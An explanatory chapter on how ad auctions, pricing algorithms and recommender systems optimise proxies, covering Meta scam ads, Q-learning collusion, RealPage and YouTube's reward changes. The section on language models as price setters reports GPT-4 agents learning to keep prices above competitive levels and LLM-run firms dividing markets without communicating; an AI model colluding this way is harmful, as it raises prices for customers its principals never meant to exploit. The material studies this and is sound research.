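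The action is the result the advertiser wants, such as a click, an installed app or a purchase. If an advertiser values a purchase at £30, and a user has a 2% chance of clicking and then a 5% chance of buying, the first part is worth 3p. On average, one display in 1,000 will lead to a purchase. Meta estimates quality from signs such as people hiding the ad, and from features of the ad such as withholding information to lure users into clicking. Neither company publishes its exact weights.

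Many advertisers now give the platform a budget and a goal, and its software sets the bid for each click. The software competes in the platform's auction to maximise the advertiser's reward function, such as the number of purchases for the money spent.

Platforms use a separate objective when they decide whether to change the auction. Participants in a workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues agreed unanimously that platforms put long-term business outcomes first, usually tracked by the quarter or year. Experiments are too short to observe these outcomes, so companies judge a change by short-term measures that they expect to predict them. In making the final decision, people also weigh benefits and drawbacks that the measures leave out.

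### Neutral targeting and skewed delivery

A modest difference in predicted clicks can make an ad reach mostly men, even when the advertiser asks for it to reach everyone. Suppose an employer bids £2 a click for a job ad, and the system predicts that 2% of men and 1.6% of women will click. The ad scores 4p for men and 3.2p for women. If the best competing ad scores 3.5p for everybody, the job ad wins every auction for a man but none for a woman, so only men see it.

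Prices can have the same effect even when the predictions are equal. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will go mostly to men because they are cheaper to reach.

Ali and colleagues tested this by buying ads on Facebook. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) reports that an ad's content and its budget each contributed significantly to the skew. The ads all had identical targeting, but in the most extreme cases, those for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and those for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Facebook did not report users' race, so the researchers built their audiences from voter records and inferred race from where the ads appeared.

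Users' reactions to the ads could have caused some of this, so the researchers also made pictures almost completely transparent. People saw a blank image, but software could still read it. Delivery remained skewed in much the same way, which is strong evidence that Facebook's automated predictions caused the skew. The researchers chose content likely to reveal the effect, so the study does not measure the skew for typical job ads.

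In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. The settlement did not address skewed delivery of ads with neutral targeting. In 2022 Meta settled a case brought by the US Justice Department over housing ads and agreed to change the delivery system as well. Its Variance Reduction System, introduced in 2023, compares the sex and estimated race of people who have seen a housing ad with those of everyone eligible to see it. When the two groups differ, the system adjusts the ad's bids to bring them closer, which gives the auction a second aim that click prediction could not supply. Meta also said it would extend the system to job and credit ads.

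### Scam ads at Meta

Ranking ads by bid times click probability ignores the losses of people who click on a fraudulent ad. If an investment scam takes £5,000 from one in every 200 people who click, it collects £25 a click on average, so it can outbid most honest shops. The platform has to keep it out with a quality term in the ranking formula or a ban.

In November 2025 Reuters described internal Meta documents about scam ads, in reporting reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Users who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system matches ads to people's interests.

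Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. If those estimates were calibrated, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% would be fraudsters, and Meta would ban none of them. When the only choice is to ban an advertiser or leave it alone, a 95% threshold minimises expected harm if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the best threshold would be 50%.

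Meta also made suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win an auction, a policy it called "penalty bids". Reuters did not publish the formula, but a simple version shows why the effect on revenue is uncertain. The policy reduces the number of scam ads but raises the income from those that remain. Suppose a suspect's ad has a 4% chance of a click and a score of 12p, which Meta halves to 6p. Against a legitimate ad scoring 5p, the suspect still wins, but its price rises from £1.25 to £2.50 a click and Meta earns twice as much. Against a legitimate ad scoring 7p, the suspect now loses and Meta earns 6p instead of 7p.

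Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. That result counts against the idea that the penalty was simply a way to make more money from fraud.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of that year. Meta's estimates put that at about 4% of what it earned from the riskiest scam ads in six months. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads also counted toward the limit. The responsible manager called the limits "revenue guardrails". They restricted fraud reduction to protect revenue, whereas guardrails often restrict a revenue optimiser to protect users. Stone said the 0.15% came from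 a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

He also said that the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's approach, and that the 10% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads, but he gave no revised figure. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta planned internally to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

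Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers' identities, and Reuters reported on the results in December 2025. Taiwan's government said investment scam ads fell by 96%, although it had also introduced other measures. But Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, where Taiwan's rule left its objective unchanged, and Meta's staff noted that the revenue and the harm had moved there. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

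Horwitz also tested the system by buying ads that offered a 10% weekly return. Meta's software suggested ten new versions, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and offered to try them all and move his money to those that did best. This is much like a bandit problem, with each version of the ad as a lever. Horwitz declined, but his original ads ran and brought in more than three dozen enquiries.

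A consumer group sued Meta over scam ads in April 2026, followed by Santa Clara County, California, in May and Rhode Island, the first US state to do so, in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Rhode Island objects to the higher prices Meta charges suspected scam advertisers and wants the company to give up its profits from the ads. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on Facebook because federal securities law barred the claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

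On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), suggests remedies including verifying advertisers and making scams easier to report. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta can contest the finding before the Commission decides. It has "firmly" rejected it, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

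## Pricing algorithms: when every seller maximises its own profit

A shop that rewards its pricing algorithm for profit is rewarding what it wants, not a proxy, and its accounts record the result. This can still harm customers when several sellers in one market do the same, because each seller's profit depends on the prices the others charge. If all the algorithms learn to keep prices high, every firm makes the profit it wanted and customers pay more.

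Firms that agree to keep prices high are running a cartel, which is illegal. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, note that competition authorities are fairly lenient about tacit collusion, partly because they think it is very hard for human managers to achieve. Their experiments tested whether it is also hard for algorithms.

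### How a Q-learning seller chooses a price

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, and every morning each chooses a high price or a low one. A shop's profit for the day depends on both choices:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges high | £100 | £40 |
| Shop charges low | £130 | £70 |

On any single day, a shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges. But if both charge the low price, each earns £30 less than if both had charged the high price.

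Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that takes later days into account. It keeps a table with one entry for each combination of situation and price. Here the situation is the pair of prices the shops charged yesterday, so four possible situations and two possible prices give eight entries. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price today and the price with the highest Q-value on every later day.

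At the end of each day the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (today's profit + δ × highest Q in tomorrow's situation)

Suppose the learning rate α, which sets how much one day's experience counts, is 0.1 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Yesterday both shops charged the high price, and the shop's entry for charging the low price in that situation is £900. Today it charges the low price and earns £130. Tomorrow it will have just undercut its rival, and its highest entry for that situation is £700. The new estimate of the value of the cut is therefore £130 + 0.9 × £700, or £760. Because α is 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way from £900 to £760, to £886.

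The formula contains no model of the rival. The rival's behaviour affects it only through the profits and situations that follow each choice, but that is enough for the algorithm to learn about retaliation. Suppose the rival answers any cut with two days at the low price and then goes back to the high one. Charging the high price every day is worth £1,000 in discounted profit. A single cut brings in £130 today, £70 on each of the next two days and £100 a day after that, for a discounted total of £979, so keeping the high price is better. If the price war lasted only one day, the cut would be worth £1,003, slightly more than keeping the high price.

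### A simulated market

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning sellers in a simulated market. Their products differed slightly, each unit cost 1 to make, and shoppers could buy either product or neither. The competitive price was about 1.47, the level at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

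The sellers chose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and remembered both prices from the previous period. Each table therefore covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The sellers started by picking prices at random and did so less often over time. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and generally stopped a session once neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

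On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the algorithms' average profits were between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of exploration. In the main setting the average was 85%, which in this market is about 44% more profit than under competition. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since an algorithm that has learned badly may also charge too much. So the researchers waited until prices had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When the starting price was 1.78, for example, the other seller cut its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money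 for the seller that made them.

After a small forced price cut, both sellers priced below the reduced level before prices recovered. This is hard to explain as a drift back to the system's resting point, but it is consistent with punishment. Further tests removed the conditions that collusion needs. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, made only modest extra profits. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.35, which give little weight to later retaliation, reached 16% on the scale, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from having only 15 prices to choose from.

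### Is the collusion real, and would it happen outside a simulation?

Training takes a long time. In a typical setting, the sellers needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with German petrol stations, which change their prices about once an hour. At that rate, a million periods would take 114 years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms can train their software in a simulation, where a session takes seconds. But what a seller learns in simulation applies mostly to the rival it trained with. When the researchers paired trained sellers with new rivals, profits dropped from 85% to about 20% on the researchers' scale. Profits then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, which could still be years at one price change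 an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* weakens the objection that learning takes too long by showing that a more advanced class of algorithms can learn to collude much sooner in the same market, although only in some runs.

Whether sellers collude also depends on which algorithms they use. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of early experiments, describes a test that matched a Q-learning seller with one that used a neural network in place of the table. The faster learner exploited the slower one, and they did not collude. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that kept exploring enough did not collude, and adds that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. The 2020 experiment is good evidence that collusion without communication is possible, but it provides little evidence of how common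 such collusion is.

A deeper objection is that the high prices may be mistakes. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises simulations by Asker and colleagues, who traced high prices to Q-learning updating only its estimate for the price just charged. A seller that earns little from a low price during a price war may rarely charge it again, and so not learn that it would now earn a good profit. The sellers in these simulations had no memory of past prices, so threats of retaliation could not have kept their prices high.

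Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference comes from how the algorithms explore, and that sellers which explore at random learn genuine collusion even when they update one entry at a time. Their 2020 results support this. In the main setting, sellers lost an average of only 0.2% of their profit by not responding optimally to their rival. In about half the sessions, neither seller could have done better, so poor learning can't explain the high prices in those sessions.

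Customers pay the same either way, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts. If prices are high by mistake, a firm can make more money by buying better software and undercutting its rivals, so the problem should shrink as algorithms improve. If retaliation keeps prices high, better software won't help customers. Ordinary revenue management systems can also make mistakes of this kind. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt on systems that ignore competitors when they estimate demand. Such systems can underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away, and so charge too much.

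### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for effects of pricing software in a real market, German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records but no list of the stations that had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method mostly identified real adopters.

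Simply comparing adopters with other stations could still be misleading. A station might buy the software because its local market is already changing, for instance because a rival is about to close. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from decisions at its brand's headquarters, which affect whether the station gets the software but should have little to do with local conditions.

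Adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins only at stations that had local competitors. Assad, Clark and colleagues reported in a 2020 version of the study that, in markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one station adopted and rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be a little over 2 cents. In the published study, margins in markets with three stations also rose only if all three adopted.

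This study is the best field evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition. Better demand forecasting alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. But the researchers could not see how the software worked, so they can't tell whether it learned to collude as the simulated sellers did. A fixed rule that matches every rival's price cut within minutes could have a similar effect, because a station has little reason to cut its price if it expects its rival to match the cut before many drivers notice.

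### Language models as price setters

A firm can also hand pricing to a language model and state the goal in words. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each period the model received its instructions, a record of recent prices and profits, and its own earlier notes, then set a price. The instructions were to maximise the firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion. When two copies of the model competed, prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, which largely answers the objection about training time.

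Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. Two versions set the same goal, but one warned the model against doing anything that would undermine profitability, while the other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were clearly higher under the first. The researchers' analysis of the models' notes suggested that this was partly to avoid price wars.

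With Q-learning, an auditor can see exactly what the seller is maximising by reading the reward function. A language model's instructions are easier to read but less informative, because a phrase that looks like harmless business advice can change the price. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of the effect may be different in current models. The general result is not limited to one kind of market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to sell. Without communicating directly, the firms divided the market by specialising in different goods.

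### RealPage: shared data and common recommendations

The best-known legal case about pricing software involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. The case does not depend on algorithms learning to retaliate. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that two of RealPage's products used private data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. In the newer product, one model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and others how likely a current tenant was to renew. Landlords who should have been competing for tenants thus took recommendations from one system that drew on all their records.

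The US government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully shared sensitive data and aligned their rents. They also objected to rules in the software, called "guardrails", that overrode the model's usual output in ways that tended to push rents up. If a guardrail let a recommended rent rise by 5% at a time but fall by only 1%, for example, it would take five cuts to reverse one rise.

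RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The software may no longer use competing landlords' private data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on such data, but only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. Any limits on rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The settlement included no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States*.

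The states' case continues after a judge refused to dismiss it at the start of October (Nguyen, *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*, 2026). Some landlords have settled with the states, including LivCor, which agreed to pay $7 million and stop using other landlords' private data to set rents (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026).

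Renters brought their own class action in Tennessee, where a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists dozens of landlords and managers as settling defendants, but not RealPage. The settling defendants all deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. Because of the settlements, five attorneys general cannot claim damages for their residents, but they can still seek fines and court orders (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The District of Columbia's attorney general, one of the five, was due to take RealPage and several landlords to trial in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get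 DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

### Pricing laws of 2025 and 2026

New York passed a law in 2025 that bans landlords from using software of this kind to set rents. A federal judge in Manhattan has temporarily blocked part of the law, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to show that it restricts free speech (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The state has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). A separate New York law of 2025 requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, expects laws on personalised pricing to face free-speech challenges too. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries and bans firms from using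 a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It would not obviously cover two shops that each run their own Q-learning software and never communicate. For such cases, Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the algorithms and test them in a simulation of the market, which they could not do with a human manager.

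## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveyed satisfaction

YouTube has no record of whether people were glad they watched a video, only clicks, viewing times, likes, shares and some survey answers. The company has changed what its recommendation system rewards more than once, each time because the old measure favoured videos that people did not much value. These choices affect a lot of viewing, because people watch more through recommendations than through searches or channel subscriptions.

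### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to increase the number of views. As YouTube told video makers that August, this rewarded videos that attracted clicks, for instance with revealing thumbnails, over videos that kept people watching.

YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendation system gives the example of a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. Several videos have thumbnails that suggest match footage but show fans talking about the match in their bedrooms. Suppose she opens five of these, leaves each after ten seconds, then finds the highlights and watches for 20 minutes. If the reward is 1 per click, the system receives 6, whereas it would have received only 1 if it had shown her the highlights first. If the reward is watch time, the five misleading videos contribute 50 seconds in total and the highlights contribute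 20 minutes.

When YouTube added watch time to the system in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. A fall was likely if people were opening fewer videos by mistake, but the figure doesn't show how many lost views were mistakes. Total viewing time rose at once and kept rising as engineers made further changes. This is good evidence that the new reward worked as a target, but weaker evidence that viewers were happier.

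YouTube's stated aim was to increase viewing across a whole visit. By that measure, a two-minute clip that leads to 20 more minutes of viewing is worth 22 minutes, while a ten-minute video after which the viewer leaves is worth ten. Some video makers had been shortening their videos so that people would watch a larger share of each one, and others had been lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these tactics could backfire.

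YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people liked what they found. It also had commercial reasons to want people to watch for longer. Households were watching several hours of television a day, and YouTube hoped to become a more important part of their lives and earn more for its partners. Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube uses measures like watch time to guide most of its business and technical decisions, including how it pays staff, so its engineers had much the same target as the algorithm.

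### Predicting watch time with weighted logistic regression

The system ranks videos by expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one display of a video's title and thumbnail to one person. Expected watch time is the chance of a click multiplied by the average viewing time after a click. Covington, Adams and Sargin estimated it with weighted logistic regression in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016).

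Ordinary logistic regression predicts yes-or-no outcomes. The model gives each impression a score s, and training adjusts the model until e^s matches the odds of a click. The odds are the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. If people click on 40 of 1,000 similar impressions, the odds are 40/960, or about 0.042.

The weighted version changes how much each example counts in training. An unclicked impression still counts once, but a clicked one counts in proportion to the time the person spent watching. If the unit is minutes, a click followed by six minutes of viewing counts six times. Here is how that works for two videos:

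| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 4% |
| Minutes watched after a click | 1 | 6 |
| Clicks in 1,000 impressions | 100 | 40 |
| Clicks × minutes watched | 100 | 240 |
| Unclicked impressions | 900 | 960 |
| Learned odds | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| True expected watch time in minutes | 0.100 | 0.240 |

A system rewarded for clicks would show video A. The weighted model prefers B by more than two to one, and its odds are close to the true number of minutes per impression. The reason is visible in the formula for the odds:

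learned odds = total minutes watched ÷ (impressions − clicks)

= (total minutes watched ÷ impressions) × 1 ÷ (1 − click rate)

The first bracket is the expected watch time per impression. The rest is close to 1 when clicks are rare. It is 1.04 for video B and 1.11 for video A. YouTube ranked videos by e^s instead of converting the score into a probability, so the output was roughly an amount of time.

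*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* derives this result and checks it on simulated data. When about one impression in 1,000 led to a click, the estimate was within 0.1% of the true average. When half of the impressions did, the estimate was 12.6 and the true average was 6.3.

An error that large can put videos in the wrong order. A video with a 50% chance of a click and one minute of viewing per click has learned odds of 1.0. One with a 10% chance and seven minutes per click has odds of only 0.78, although it brings in more viewing per impression (0.7 minutes against 0.5). This should be uncommon on YouTube. According to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*, half of all channels and videos have click rates between 2% and 10%, which would make the estimates 2% to 11% too high. But those rates are averages over many viewers, and a fan may be far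 more likely to click on a new video from a favourite channel.

### Why long videos do well

Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of clicking on each of two videos. One is a three-minute cookery clip she would love and watch to the end. The other is an hour-long documentary she would give up on after six minutes. The clip's expected watch time is 0.15 minutes and the documentary's is 0.30, so the system shows her the documentary.

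This advantage can grow over time, as Jin, Ren and colleagues explain in *Invariant Feature Learning for Counterfactual Watch-time Prediction in Video Recommendation*. A system that maximises watch time shows long videos more often, so they make up more of the data that trains the next version of the model. This makes it harder to separate the effect of a video's length from the effect of a viewer's interest.

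One correction is to compare each video only with others of similar length. Engineers sort videos into groups by duration and train a model to predict where a viewing time will rank within its group. Three minutes might be in the 95th percentile for short clips, while six minutes might be in the 40th percentile for hour-long films. Using more groups makes the comparisons fairer but leaves fewer examples in each, which makes the estimates noisier.

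Another approach estimates how long someone would have watched if the video had not ended. When a viewer finishes a three-minute clip, the log is the same whether they wanted ten more minutes or had seen enough. A third correction, from Jin and colleagues, penalises the model during training if its internal description of the viewer and the video is statistically related to the video's length. In their tests on two public datasets and one from a working platform, this gave more accurate predictions than earlier methods.

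Better predictions don't necessarily remove the preference for long videos. The last step of the group-based method converts the predicted percentile back into minutes. The prediction is then three minutes for the clip and six for the documentary, so a system rewarded for minutes still picks the documentary. To favour the clip, the platform would have to rank by percentile or use a different reward.

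### Asking viewers whether it was worth it

YouTube acknowledged in a 2021 account that some watch time is worth less than the rest. The account's author, who helped build the system, describes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It also asks viewers who give very low or high ratings why they did so.

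Most viewers never answer a survey about most of the videos they watch, so YouTube trained a model to predict how they would have answered. Suppose the system multiplied predicted viewing time by the predicted chance of a high rating. A video with a predicted viewing time of 20 minutes and a 30% chance would score 6, while one with ten minutes and an 80% chance would score 8 and rank higher. YouTube has not published its actual formula, which also draws on clicks, shares, likes and dislikes.

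The cut-off at four stars discards some information, because 20 minutes on a video rated three stars count for nothing, just like 20 minutes on a video rated one star.

YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data and uses them to check the model's predictions. This is a sensible test, but it covers only people who answer surveys, so it can't detect whether those who ignore them have different tastes. As with ads, the optimiser's curse makes the winning videos' predicted ratings too high on average.

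In 2019, according to Fortune, YouTube was planning a measure called "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work. In *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), YouTube engineers Wu, Zhao and colleagues describe a system that YouTube launched first on the page where people watch videos, then on its home page and in Shorts, its section for short videos. The system's main reward is satisfaction with the videos watched, added up over the viewer's later activity with a discount factor.

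Their system also estimates what happens if a viewer leaves a list of suggestions without clicking. She may go to the home page and find something better there, so leaving still has some value. Suppose that value is 5 points of satisfaction, and the system has to choose between two videos:

| | Video C | Video D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she clicks instead of leaving | 50% | 80% |
| Later satisfaction if she clicks | 10 | 7 |
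| Score if leaving counts as 0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Score if leaving counts as 5 | 7.5 | 6.6 |

If the system assigns no value to the viewer leaving, it picks the video that is harder to resist over the one she would like more, and assigning the proper value to leaving reverses that choice.

Wu and colleagues tested this on live traffic by setting the value of leaving to zero. The satisfaction credited to the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, which a team judged only on that page would have counted as a success, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%.

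### Demoting tabloid and borderline videos

Satisfaction is still an incomplete reward. As YouTube points out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. The company therefore overrides its usual ranking for some kinds of content.

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. It reports that this kind of demotion raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving the videos alone. If the system had already been getting as much watch time as possible, a restriction could only have reduced it, so the system's predictions must have missed something. The most likely explanation is a delayed effect, in which people watch the sensational videos but then visit less. YouTube also reports that most viewers it surveyed did not want "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking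 its rules, and that many found them upsetting.

YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. Human evaluators use published guidelines to rate whether videos are inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. A model trained on these ratings then rates every video on the site. YouTube reports that in the United States, the time people spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%. It aims to keep views from such recommendations below 0.5% of all views.

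These figures all come from YouTube itself. The 70% fall is relative to a level that YouTube does not give, and it depends on YouTube's classification of videos, so borderline videos that the model misses are not counted. Brookings notes that outside researchers lack the data to audit the system. They can collect recommendations automatically or ask volunteers for their viewing histories, but those histories do not separate what people wanted from what YouTube offered them.

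Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021 they reported 3,362 videos, and 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. The system was therefore still recommending videos that some people regretted, but the reports do not show that recommended videos were worse than others. If recommendations also accounted for 71% of everything the volunteers watched, then they reported recommended videos at the same rate as other videos. The volunteers had also chosen to join a study about regrettable videos, so they may not have been typical users.

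### Why platforms do not simply reward retention

If satisfied users come back, a platform could skip surveys and reward the system when users return or renew their subscriptions. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention their "north star" but conclude that optimising for it alone is impractical.

Subscription renewal is a slow and sparse signal. A member who sees 40 recommended titles a day sees about 1,200 in a month, then renews or cancels. Her decision does not show which of the 1,200 helped. She may also cancel because she has lost her job, or stay because her children like one cartoon.

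Small changes in retention are hard to detect, even in a large test. Suppose 97% of members renew each month and better recommendations would raise this to 97.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Netflix would need about 450,000 members in each group and would have to run the test for at least a month. A test of that size might be acceptable for judging one finished design, but a learning algorithm has to compare thousands of titles for every member.

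Netflix trains its system on a proxy reward calculated from how a member responds to each recommended title, such as by playing it, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up. Pan and colleagues consider the rate at which people play recommended titles a strong baseline, but warn that over-optimising it promotes clickbait.

Some of these responses take weeks to arrive, and many members never rate what they watch. If Netflix waited for them all, the system would be out of date and especially bad at recommending new releases. So a second model predicts the missing responses. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for playing a series, 2 for finishing it and 3 for a thumbs-up. After a member has watched 20 minutes, the model predicts a 60% chance that she will finish and a 20% chance of a thumbs-up. The reward for now is 1 + 1.2 + 0.6, or 2.8. If she later finishes the series and the predicted chance of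 a thumbs-up rises to 40%, the reward becomes 1 + 2 + 1.2, or 4.2.

Pan and colleagues also report that when their engineers improve the model without changing the reward, the new model often does better on stored data but then shows no gain in long-term satisfaction, or even a loss, in A/B tests. They attribute this to the reward being a proxy that does not fully match satisfaction. They therefore adjust the reward until the better model also does better with real members.

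### Pinterest's search for early signs of return

Pinterest, where people browse images called pins and save the ones they like, has looked for early behaviour that predicts whether users will come back. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict who would be in that 4% from what they did on the day between the two fortnights.

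Clicks were a misleading sign of sustained return. Someone who clicks on ten of 500 pins has more clicks than someone who clicks on four of 50, but a lower click rate (2% versus 8%). When the researchers compared each person's click rate with that person's recent rate, a higher rate went with a lower chance of sustained return. Saving pins and exploring related ones still went with a higher chance.

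The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations. People who already plan to redecorate a kitchen may save more pins and also come back more often, in which case persuading others to save pins would do little to bring them back. So Pinterest tested the new rewards in experiments. When it rewarded recommendations that led people to download pins or take screenshots of them later in the visit, the number of weekly users rose by 0.1%, and visits with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search, rose by 0.36%.

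Pinterest's engineers penalised disappointing pins by lowering the ranking of those that people were likely to open and abandon within a second. Overall results on the home page looked good, but the penalty initially did harm. Longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and returning less often. The penalty had also drawn activity away from other parts of the site.

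The engineers then found that less active users often went on to save or click after looking at a pin for only half a second. Under a one-second threshold, some of their useful visits had counted as failures. With a half-second threshold for these users and one second for the most active ones, total time on Pinterest rose by 0.35% in a month-long test, and the trend in active users was positive for both groups.

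Another Pinterest system limits how much one person's behaviour can count. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, use reinforcement learning to choose the weights in the home page's ranking formula each time someone requests a page. The system chooses from 49 combinations of two weights, one for predicted saves and one for predicted views of related pins. Its reward for saves is

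reward = the smaller of 1 and the number of saves

A request therefore earns 1 whether it leads to two saves or 200. The reward for views of related pins works the same way.

The cap keeps rare extremes from distorting what the system learns. Suppose that in 1,000 requests, one combination of weights leads to one save on each of 100 requests, while another leads to 200 saves on a single request and none on the rest. If the reward were the number of saves, the second combination would look twice as good because of one person. With the cap, the totals are 100 and 1. The drawback is that once someone has saved one pin on a request, the system gets no extra reward for helping them find a second.

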